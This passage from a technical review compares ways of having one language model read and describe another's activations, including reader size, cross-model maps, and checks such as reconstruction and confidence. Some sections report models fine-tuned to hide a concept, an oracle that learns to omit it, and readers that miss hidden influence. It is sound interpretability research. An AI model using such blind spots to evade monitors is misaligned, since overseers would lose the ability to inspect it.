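Further training on differences helped the NLA for Qwen2.5 7B much more than the one for Gemma 3 12B. After training on six of the secret-word copies, the Qwen NLA named the secret in 35.8% of its descriptions of seven other copies, up from 9.2%. It rarely mentioned the wrong secrets, so it seems to have become better at reading differences, not just more likely to mention common nouns. The Gemma NLA's rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

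### Maps used on unfamiliar text

A map can become unreliable when experimenters use it on texts unlike those they fitted it on, even if neither model changes. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of models, mapping from larger models (7 to 70 billion parameters) to smaller ones (1 to 3.8 billion). This is the reverse of reading a small model with a large one, but the same problem can arise in either direction.

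Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map on the last token's activations for questions from either TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, or GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On new questions from the same set, the maps reached an R² of about 0.50 for TruthfulQA and 0.40 for GSM8K. The average R² was −3.83 when they used the TruthfulQA maps on GSM8K, and −1.73 when they used the GSM8K maps on TruthfulQA. The maps failed in this way for all 20 pairs.

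A negative R² means that a map does worse than predicting the average of the new activations every time. At −3.83, the map's squared error is almost five times that of predicting the average. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models handle verbal and mathematical reasoning in separate regions of activation space, at right angles to each other.

There is a simpler possible explanation. Take a map that ignores its input and always predicts the reader's average activation for TruthfulQA. Its R² on GSM8K is

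R² = −(distance between the two averages)² / (variance within GSM8K)

This comes to −3.83 if the averages are about twice as far apart as GSM8K activations typically lie from their own average, which is a modest distance for two such different sets of questions. A real map does use its input, but Armstrong and colleagues fitted their map on only about 570 TruthfulQA questions, while an activation has thousands of numbers. Ahmad and colleagues showed that a least-squares map responds only to directions that occur in its fitting examples, so it can easily fail to respond to the direction that separates arithmetic from trivia.

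The collapse shows that these maps are unusable outside their own domain, but a single linear map might still cover both domains. Fitting one on a mixture of the two sets would test this directly. Gabriel and colleagues did something similar when they added code and foreign-language texts to their fitting data, and accuracy on those kinds of text almost doubled.

A reader model can still write fluently when its input has become meaningless. Li and colleagues had Ministral 8B read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using LIT and, separately, Patchscopes with a fitted map. They fitted the map and trained the LIT reader on conversations with an assistant. On similar conversations, the LIT reader correctly described an assistant that expressed itself creatively and artistically. On factual texts, it usually failed. For a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave the country of origin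 as Japan. Llama, reading its own activations, answered "the Balearic Islands", which is not a country but was in the passage. With Patchscopes, Ministral responded to a passage about the iPhone 4s with a short history of the National Cash Register Company.

Li and colleagues chose these examples because they were failures, but they say most of the other outputs weren't close either. They also acknowledge that better training might have helped. The failures probably weren't due to missing knowledge in Ministral, because a LIT reader based on Ministral got 61% of such questions right when reading Ministral's own activations.

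### Planting a conflict

The shuffled version of PersonaQA comes close to a good test for conflicting knowledge. Its weakness is that a plausible answer might come from the reader or from an old association in the target. An experimenter can cancel out both by teaching opposite facts to two copies of the target:

1. Invent a few hundred people and choose a small number of real countries, so that both models know every possible answer and many people share each one. Give half of the people names that suggest a particular country and the other half names that suggest nothing.
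2. Fine-tune one copy of the target on biographies in which Alice comes from Norway and another on the same biographies with "Sweden" in its place, and likewise for everyone else.
3. Ask both copies about the facts in several ways, and train a probe on the activations that the reader will receive. If the probe finds nothing, the reader may have nothing to find, and the experimenter should try a different prompt or layer.
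4. Have the reader describe the activations of both copies for the same prompt, such as "My name is Alice".

The result is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(reader answers "Norway" | target learned Norway) − P(reader answers "Norway" | target learned Sweden)

The effect is 1 for a reader that always reports what the target learned, and 0 for one that answers "Norway" 94% of the time regardless of what the target learned. The second reader still looks 94% accurate on the first copy. An old association in the target can't produce an effect by itself, because both copies have it.

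Comparing the two groups of names shows whether the reader's expectations are causing the problem. The probe should do equally well on both groups; if it doesn't, the target may have learned one group's facts less well. If the effect is large for neutral names and small for suggestive ones, the reader is getting the information, but what the name suggests outweighs it. If the effect is small for both, the reader either isn't getting the information or can't interpret it. The experimenter can then refit the map on the fine-tuned copies, using ordinary text that doesn't mention the invented people. An improvement would mean that the old map no longer matched the target.

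A model may store facts learned from a few hundred repetitive biographies differently from facts it picked up over its whole training. Karvonen and colleagues found that knowledge planted this way can depend heavily on how someone asks for it. A reader that fails on planted facts might therefore do better on ordinary ones, so it is safest to treat the result as evidence only about facts learned in a similar way.

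### Refitting the map on a second corpus

To test whether the map suits the texts under inspection, which planted facts can't show, an experimenter can fit a second map on a different corpus, with the same layers and number of examples, and have the reader describe the same activations through both maps. For medical records, one map could be fitted on web pages and the other on medical articles.

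Some disagreement will occur anyway, so the experimenter also needs two maps fitted on separate halves of the same corpus. Suppose the reader gives the same answer through those two maps 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time through the web and medical maps. The extra disagreement comes from the choice of corpus. Repeating the readings through a single map gives a further baseline, since they can vary considerably even then. When Li and colleagues reran Patchscopes on a set of factual questions with the jobs in a different order, its average score rose from 38% to 49%.

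If the descriptions change with the corpus used to fit the map, the map fitted on texts like those being inspected is the better choice, and one fitted on both corpora is probably better still. If the descriptions stay the same, the fitting texts may not matter, or the reader may be basing its answers on its own training instead of the details of the activation. The two target copies from the planted test can distinguish these cases, because a reader that uses the activation will give different answers for the two copies with either map.

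## Whether a larger reader is a better reader

The argument for a larger reader is that it has learned more and writes better. If a small model's activation represents an obscure chemical process, a reader that has never learned about the process can't name it, however accurately it receives the activation. A larger model is more likely to have learned the concept, and to describe it in a phrase that doesn't also fit many other concepts.

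The argument for a similar reader is that it can read the target's activations without translation. A copy of the target has processed activations in this format throughout its training, so each direction already plays the same role in the copy as in the target. Any other model needs a map, or a lot of training, before it can use the activations in the same way.

Both arguments can be right, in which case the result depends on which effect is bigger. In the Patchscopes trials, which used untrained readers, a larger reader helped with Vicuna but not with Pythia. More recent experiments train the reader, so that a model other than the target can learn the target's format.

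### Five models read Llama 3.1 8B

The most direct comparison comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), by Li, Guo and colleagues at the research group Transluce and MIT. They trained five models to describe the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B: Llama 3.1 8B itself, its chat version, its predecessor Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. (This is a different group from the Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues who built PersonaQA.)

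In training, a reader receives a question, such as what a feature encodes, with the feature's direction in place of a word in the prompt. It learns to output the feature's label from Neuronpedia. Llama 3.1 70B's activations have 8,192 numbers and the target's have only 4,096, so the 70B reader also needs a projection, a linear map trained along with the reader. Li, Guo and colleagues started the projection from random numbers in one run, and in the other they first fitted it on web text to predict the 70B model's activations from the target's.

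They then tested the readers on 1,550 features held out from training and on two kinds of vector that training had not included: full activations from web text, and differences between the target's activations for two factual sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. As with GPT-4's neuron descriptions, the score is the correlation between simulated and true activations, multiplied by 100. An activation here is how strongly a token lines up with the vector.

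| Reader | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LoRA, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LoRA, fitted projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
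| Nearest neighbor | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbor baseline uses no reader and simply repeats the label of the training feature whose direction best matches the vector. The untrained model had five attempts at each vector, with the vector inserted at different strengths, and the table includes only the best one.

With the fitted projection, the 70B reader ties with the 8B reader on held-out features. So it can write adequate descriptions, and the projection gives it enough information to describe a single feature. On full activations, its score drops to 33.8, against 49.7 for the 8B reader, and it does worse than looking up a label. The larger reader therefore fails to apply what it learned from features to the activations they came from.

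A full activation is a sum of many features plus a large component that most activations share. The 70B reader probably lost ground on full activations because it had only learned to interpret features one at a time, while the 8B reader could already interpret combinations because it processes them in every layer. The shared component is a less likely cause because it largely cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, and the 70B reader lost about as much ground on these differences (20.6 against 32.0).

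The projection clearly affects the score. The two 70B runs differ only in the projection's starting point, and fitting it beforehand raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. This closed 57% of the gap to the 8B reader without changing the 70B model's knowledge or writing ability.

### Other explanations for the 70B result

Li, Guo and colleagues trained the 70B reader only with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. LoRA itself is unlikely to have held the 70B reader back, since the 8B reader did slightly better with LoRA than with full training, scoring 50.6 against 49.7 on full activations.

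This argument has a gap, because the projection in the 70B runs also received only a LoRA-style correction, which can change the matrix along just a few directions. A random projection therefore stays mostly random, and a fitted one stays close to where it started. This limited training may explain the 70B reader's weaker result, and the 8B LoRA reader's good result can't rule that out because that reader has no projection. Qwen3 8B, whose random projection was fully trained, scored 21.1 on full activations, compared with 12.6 for the 70B model. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two readers also differ in other ways.

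The fitted projection may also have connected the wrong layers. The published formula pairs layers with the same number, but the target has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. If Li, Guo and colleagues fitted the projection that way, it paired the target's last layers with layers less than halfway through the larger model. A projection fitted at matching relative depths might have done better.

The larger reader could have an advantage on held-out features that is obscured by flaws in the labels. Neuronpedia's own labels score 43.3 on the simulator, slightly less than the best readers. All the readers were trained to imitate these labels, so training did not reward a model for writing a better description. Li, Guo and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that a judge model had marked as completely different from the label, and attributed only about 27 to ordinary mistakes by the reader. In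 most of the other cases, the label was vague or wrong. For example, one label described "technical terms" for a feature that activates on phrases like "rather than", while the reader correctly described the feature as marking contrasts.

Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the ranking to how similar each reader's activations are to the target's. They compared how strongly the target's features showed up in the same places in both models and found an average correlation of 94% for Llama 3 8B, 89% for the chat version, 54% for the 70B model after projection and 0.1% for Qwen3 8B. The scores on full activations follow the same order. But four readers is a small sample, and the Qwen figure is very weak evidence because directions in unrelated models aren't comparable without a fitted map.

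Similarity to the target also can't be all that matters. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, the judge model gave its chat version a score of 57 for matching the published labels and gave the model itself 43. Llama 3.1 8B got 34, barely more than looking up the nearest label. The chat version differs slightly from the target but is presumably better at following an instruction to describe something, so general ability seems to help once the format is nearly right.

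The clearest practical advantage of a similar reader is that it needs fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen3 8B reached 46% of its final score, which was much lower than Llama's.

### An advantage that doesn't come from reading

A model can also explain itself well because it would do the same thing in the same situation. Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict what happens when an experimenter copies an activation from one sentence into the target model's run on another. The readers received the sentence, the activation and the place where it was inserted. When Qwen was the target, the Qwen reader predicted the result exactly 64.0% of the time, and the Llama reader did so 54.1% of the time.

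They then trained a Qwen reader without the activation. It still got 59.9% right, more than the Llama reader that had the activation. Similarly, when Llama was the target, a Llama reader scored 48.6% with the activation and 45.2% without it, while the Qwen reader that had the activation scored 41.7%. Much of the same-model advantage on this task must therefore come from the rest of the prompt, probably because a copy of the target can work out how the target would answer.

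On another task, the readers received no activations and had to predict how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint from the question. Qwen was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. No map was involved, so a poor map can't explain the difference.

All of these models have about 8 billion parameters, but the result suggests a problem for larger readers too. A larger model answers more questions correctly, but that doesn't help it predict which ones a small model gets wrong. If it assumes that the target reasons as it does, it will tend to describe a more capable model than the target.

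### Llama 3.1 8B read by Ministral 8B

Switching to a reader from a different model family can ruin a reading even when the reader's size stays the same. Besides the failed descriptions of the paella and iPhone passages, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues report scores for Ministral 8B and Llama as readers of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested factual questions, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The LIT version of Ministral received Llama's activations directly and had to learn their format during training.

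| Percent correct | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIT, Llama reader, as printed | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 |
| LIT, Llama reader, layer 15 | 78 | 30 | 68 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| LIT, Ministral reader, layer 15 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Patchscopes, Llama reader | 9 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
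| Patchscopes, Ministral reader | 13 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 8 |

The paper compares the first row with Ministral's results. The caption gives layer 15 for the whole comparison, but this row is identical to an average over layers 1 to 15 reported elsewhere in the paper. The second row, from a different table, is the like-for-like comparison. Using it changes little except for food. The Llama reader averages 61% over the six questions and the Ministral reader 8%.

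Ministral answered 68% of these questions correctly when it got the texts themselves, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The questions differed from the training conversations, and the Llama reader generalized to them while the Ministral reader didn't. The 70B reader similarly did fine on vectors like those in its training but badly on others.

Changing the reader mattered much less for Patchscopes, mainly because accuracy was already low. With one layer of the target and one layer of the reader, even Llama reading itself got only about 12% right. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested no model larger than 8B and leave open whether readings get more or less faithful with size.

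### Where larger readers did better

The best evidence for larger readers comes from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which connects models of different families with a trained adapter. The adapter turns a single activation into 64 vectors, which take the place of words at the start of the reader's prompt.

Training has two stages. The first trains the adapter, with the reader fixed, to make the reader reproduce the text behind the activation, using about 470,000 short texts. The second trains the adapter and a LoRA correction to the reader together on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts. The adapter must be retrained for each new target and each layer.

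The experiment compared Qwen3 readers of four sizes on 1,500 test questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. ROUGE-L measures how much of the expected answer's wording appears in the same order in the reader's answer, and BERTScore measures how similar the two answers are in meaning.

| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
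| Qwen3 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same method | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activation oracle | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIT | 0.285 | 0.370 |

Scores mostly rise with the reader's size. According to the paper's text, the 8B reader did worse than the 4B reader on every measure of its answers, but in the published figures it did better on three of the four. The 14B reader did better than any of the readers based on the target, even though it comes from a different model family.

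The larger foreign reader's lead over Llama reading itself with the same method is only about 0.01 on both measures, and the paper gives no significance test for this pair. The 95% interval for the difference in ROUGE-L between Llama and the 4B reader runs from 0.002 to 0.022. If the larger reader's lead is similarly uncertain, it is barely distinguishable from zero. The safer conclusion is that a larger foreign reader can match a same-model reader.

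Qwen3 4B read Gemma 3 4B about as well as Gemma itself did. Of all the targets Qwen3 4B read, it scored highest on Yi 1.5 34B, a model more than eight times its size. So neither a different family nor a smaller reader is much of an obstacle to this method. Adjustment to a new target seems to happen mostly in the adapter. When the experimenters kept a LoRA correction learned on Qwen3 4B's activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama, ROUGE-L fell from 0.274 to 0.257.

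The foreign readers did much better here than in the other two experiments, probably mainly because they trained on what they were later tested on: full activations and questions about short texts. Li, Guo and colleagues trained their readers on single features and then tested them on full activations, and Ministral trained on conversations but was tested on factual questions. The adapter, with about 241 million parameters, is also far more flexible than a linear map. This probably helps it translate between the two models' representations, but it also means that the adapter could do some of the interpreting.

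The result is also limited evidence about reading a small model, because every question was about the text that the target had processed, so a reader could succeed by recovering the text and answering from that. The gains from size were largest for facts and summaries, where a larger model is also better at filling in what it only partly recovers. Without the adapter's input, the fine-tuned reader did much worse on these questions, so the answers depend on the activation. Repeating that control at every reader size would show how much of the improvement comes from better guessing.

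The answers were also often wrong in their details. Two judge models checked samples of 50 answers each. For questions about facts, they found the topic at least partly right in 64% and 70% of cases, but the details in only 30% and 24%. When one text reported that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, the reader described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. A larger reader might make fewer such mistakes or more convincing ones.

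### A similar reader can share a blind spot

Similarity to the model being read can also make a reader worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied copies of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned to use a concept without disclosing it. An activation oracle trained on such a copy's activations was often worse at naming that copy's concept than an oracle trained on the original model. It could still name the concepts of other copies fairly well, so it hadn't become a bad reader in general.

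A probe could still find the concept inside the failing oracle, even though the oracle often gave a different answer with confidence. The oracle had apparently received the information but learned to leave it out of its answers. Its confidence does not reveal this problem, but a second oracle with a different training history can.

The oracles all started from Qwen3 8B and differed only in whose activations they were trained on, so the blind spot can appear without any difference in size. It is unknown whether a larger reader trained on the same activations would also develop it. The effect was weaker for copies trained to refuse questions about the concept, and every oracle read those copies poorly. The evidence comes from one 8B model in an artificial task, so it's unclear how common such blind spots are elsewhere. The result is still a reason not to rely only on the reader closest to the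 target, even if that reader has the best average score.

### Testing size and family separately

The four Qwen3 readers of Llama 3.1 8B differed mainly in size. Switching from the Llama 3.1 8B reader to the 70B reader increased size, but also replaced a copy of the target with a different model and added a projection. Separating these effects requires a single target, the same training examples for every reader, and readers of different sizes within each of at least two model families. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the readers could be Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, plus Qwen3 8B and 32B. Comparing the two Qwen3 readers would isolate the effect of size better, because neither is the target.

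The copy of the target should also have to learn a map, as the other readers do. The experimenter can ensure this by applying a fixed random rotation to the target's activations before the copy receives them. The rotation loses no information, but it puts every feature in an unfamiliar direction. If the copy's score on full activations then falls to the level of the 70B reader, its advantage came from the format. If it recovers its usual score after training, the 70B reader's problem has another cause. All the maps should get full training, not just a low-rank correction, and should start from a fit between layers at similar relative depths.

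A fixed training budget can mean the same number of examples or the same amount of computation. The 70B model needs roughly nine times as much computation per example as the 8B model, so with equal computation it would train on far fewer examples. Equal examples are better for finding out which reader is more accurate, while equal computation is better for deciding which one to use. Either way, the experimenter should also record scores during training. If the larger reader is still improving when the copy has leveled off, some of the gap comes only from a lack of data.

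Finally, the results should include full activations as well as held-out features, because the 70B reader looked as good as the 8B reader on features alone. It would also help to train one version of each reader on features only and another on a mixture of features and full activations, then test both on new activations. If the mixture closes the gap, the larger reader only lacked training on full activations. If a gap remains even with plenty of examples, either the map loses information the larger reader needs or the larger reader can't interpret the mapped activations. The round trip and the reader's own probe can then help distinguish these two explanations.

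## Checks that a wrong reading can pass

The comparisons so far ranked readers mostly by how often their answers were right. But a right answer is evidence that the reader has read the target only if the reader had no easier way to get it. A larger reader has more easy ways because it knows more and can infer more from a text. Two other common checks have similar gaps. One tests whether a description is good enough to rebuild the activation, and the other asks the reader how confident it is.

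### Answering from the text

The factual questions on which Ministral did so badly as a reader of Llama, such as what a country's currency is, are a standard benchmark. Li and colleagues, who built PersonaQA, had each model answer these questions by reading its own activations. They also gave the questions and the texts to an ordinary copy of each model, without activations or training as a reader.

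| Average over six kinds of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained reader (LIT) with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model with the text only | 64% | 68% |

The trained Llama reader beat the text-only model on two of the six questions, athletes' positions (66% against 59%) and athletes' sports (84% against 76%). This may only reflect answering style. An answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens, and training as a reader teaches a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model can use up its 20 tokens before giving the answer.

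We can't tell from the tie on this benchmark whether the trained reader ignored the target's knowledge, because a reader that gets only the country's name from the activations can supply the currency itself.

Li and colleagues then tested whether activations preserve enough of the text for that. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to write out the text behind a set of activations. They gave the inverter Llama 3.1 8B's activations from layer 15 for the benchmark texts, and passed the rebuilt texts, with the questions, to an ordinary Llama that never received an activation. When the inverter had the activations of all the tokens, Llama got 64% right on average, compared with 61% for the trained reader at the same layer. When it had only one token's activation, the best inverter led to about 30% correct answers, compared with about 10% for patching that activation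 into a single layer. (The paper says that inversion always won these like-for-like comparisons, but in its own tables the trained reader is ahead on athletes' positions and sports.)

Text inversion means answering a question about an activation by recovering the input text and reasoning from it. The experiment shows that this method would be enough to do well on the benchmark, not that the trained readers use it. If they did, we couldn't tell from accuracy alone, and a larger reader could score higher just because it had learned more about the things the texts mention.

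### Tasks where the text doesn't help

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles on three tasks that text inversion can't solve. The target model was Qwen3 32B, and its oracle had started as a copy of it.

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to name the answer to a problem from activations recorded before the target wrote any of it. It kept giving the same few numbers. "10" and "12" came up for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369.
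- **Hidden influence.** The target had changed its answer to suit a preference the user expressed, and its written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell such cases from ones without any influence. Its AUC was 0.60 at best. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)
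- **Missing information.** The target worked on puzzles that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact. Jakkli and colleagues picked out neutral phrases that appeared in both situations, such as "No, because it's a", so that the tokens were identical and only the target's state differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

The puzzle result is the most informative because it compares different states behind the same words. The arithmetic result is weaker because the target may not have computed the answer by that point. For hidden influence, a probe on the same activations reached an AUC of 0.77, but this was measured on its training examples and there were only 20 prompts, so it's unclear how much an ideal reader could have found.

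The oracle did better at explaining why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues checked these successes by editing the earlier reasoning so that the target backtracked for a different reason, but they left unchanged the tokens whose activations the oracle received. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens, which is what text inversion would produce.

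The last case study involved topics that Chinese models censor. Qwen3 contains information about the persecution of Falun Gong, for example, but refuses to discuss it or gives false answers. The oracle is also a copy of Qwen3 and contains the same information, so it can seem to read what the target is hiding when it is drawing on its own knowledge. On some prompts it revealed more without any activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship. The oracle relied mainly on its own knowledge even though it was the same size as the target. The problem would be worse with a larger reader, which probably contains more information about the topic than the target does.

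Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that scoring makes the oracles look worse than they are. On a task about hidden influence, the original oracle for Qwen3 8B got 50% right because it tends to answer "No" whatever the question. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83. Scoring can't fully explain the earlier result from Jakkli and colleagues, which was already an AUC (0.60), unless they calculated it from the written answers. The targets also differed in size between the two studies.

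Bauer and colleagues also found that the oracle needs activations from enough tokens. When it had to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to backtrack, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen3 8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when given the full text instead of activations.

Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions to improve the oracles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On AObench, their set of tests designed to be robust to text inversion, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Further changes, including reading five neighboring layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435. The new oracle was also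 less vague and invented fewer details, but they call the gain in capability marginal.

A larger reader might find a question easier to answer from the text than Qwen3 8B does, because it could rebuild the first part of the reasoning and continue it better. Before using such questions to test a larger reader, an experimenter would have to check that it can't answer them from the text alone.

### Rebuilding the activation from the description

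NLAs come with a check that needs no questions or answers, which is how well the second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this as the training signal. Each step goes as follows:

1. The reader, which they call the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes several descriptions.
2. The other model, the reconstructor, processes each description and outputs a vector ĥ.
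3. The reader gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖² for each description, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.
4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor so that its next outputs are closer to the true activations.

Without preparation, the reader produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to the token in question. A penalty later keeps the reader close to that style of writing. They measure success by the share of the activations' variance that the rebuilt vectors explain. After training on the summaries, this score is typically 0.3 to 0.4, so a fair part of an activation can be rebuilt from a description of the text alone. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

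The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code and found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score. But many of the descriptions' claims about the input text were false, and the share that were false stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. For example, one description wrongly stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

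Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. They imagine a description claiming both that the state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news leaves the score unchanged. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, lowers the score only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt vector.

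A simple calculation suggests why the reward does so little to correct details. Suppose a detail takes one of two values equally often and accounts for a share v of the activation's variance, and the reader names the right value with probability q. The reconstructor learns from many such claims, so it adjusts for how reliable they are and moves its vector only a fraction m = 2q − 1 of the way. The extra error from a false claim, compared with a true one, is then

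(1 + m)²v − (1 − m)²v = 4mv

If the reader is guessing, q is 0.5 and m is 0, so the reconstructor ignores the claim. A false claim then doesn't increase the error, and training doesn't push the reader toward the truth. Even if the reader is right 75% of the time, a false claim about a detail with 0.1% of the variance raises the error by only 0.2% of the variance compared with a true one, which other differences between two descriptions can easily hide.

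Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from Opus 4.6's descriptions to test how the reconstructor treats false claims. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text damaged it more than removing unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness, and rewards truth only to the extent that true claims tend to be close. The differences were noisy, and the paper calls the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

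### One in a thousand, and one false claim

Another check is whether the rebuilt vector is closer to the original activation than to other activations. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, tested this with an independently developed method similar to NLAs. For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description, turned it back into a vector, and found which of the 1,000 activations was closest to that vector. The closest was the original in 95.7% of cases, and the original was among the closest five in 99.1%.

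Chalnev notes that these figures are mostly evidence that the cycle works. They are weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, or the answers to ten well-chosen yes/no questions. If the 1,000 texts cover different subjects, the subject and the type of document could be enough to identify the right one, even if everything else in the description were wrong.

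Denamganaï compared this easy task with a harder one, using one public NLA. In each comparison, the reconstructor converted rival descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the true activation won. The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations, but only 60.2% of those against copies of itself with one claim made false. The harder test had a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so its result is compatible with guessing.

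This setup made the task easier in one way, because the reconstructor could compare the descriptions with the true activation, which a person reading them can't do. But Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. If some of the originals contained false claims, the test may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. The test also covers only claims about the input text. Nobody can construct such pairs for claims about the model's plans without already knowing those plans.

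Other results show that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Zhang and Turner found that NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but their claims differed in plausibility. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing followed NLAs for Qwen3 8B through training. The descriptions got better at revealing the historical period of a book and the technique behind a math answer, then got worse while the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information of little use for reconstruction with information that is more useful for it.

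In a short final phase of training, a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, though using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. But the judge can only check claims against the text, so this training doesn't directly correct claims about what the target model has concluded or intends.

A better check on those claims is to change the target's activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference between them to the target's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that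 this connects the state to the rhyme. But the evidence comes from the change in the target's output, and a high reconstruction score wouldn't have provided it.

### Asking the reader how sure it is

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether an auditor can use an oracle's confidence to decide when to distrust a description they can't check. They trained each target model to hint at one of 20 secret words, then asked four oracles, each based on the same model as its targets, to name the word. The word never appeared in the text, so text inversion couldn't produce it, and an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in twenty.

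For each oracle they collected 6,000 answers and compared several sources of confidence:

- The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 after its answer.
- The experimenter asks the same question 20 times with some randomness and takes the share of the most common answer.
- The experimenter gives the oracle no free choice, but calculates how probable it finds each of the 20 words.

They used two measures. The AUC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The calibration error sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the groups:

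calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total. An oracle that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, so judging a method requires both measures.

| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, free answer | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
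| Correct, forced choice | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| AUC, stated number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AUC, agreement | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AUC, forced choice | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Calibration error, stated number | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Calibration error, agreement | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Calibration error, forced choice | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

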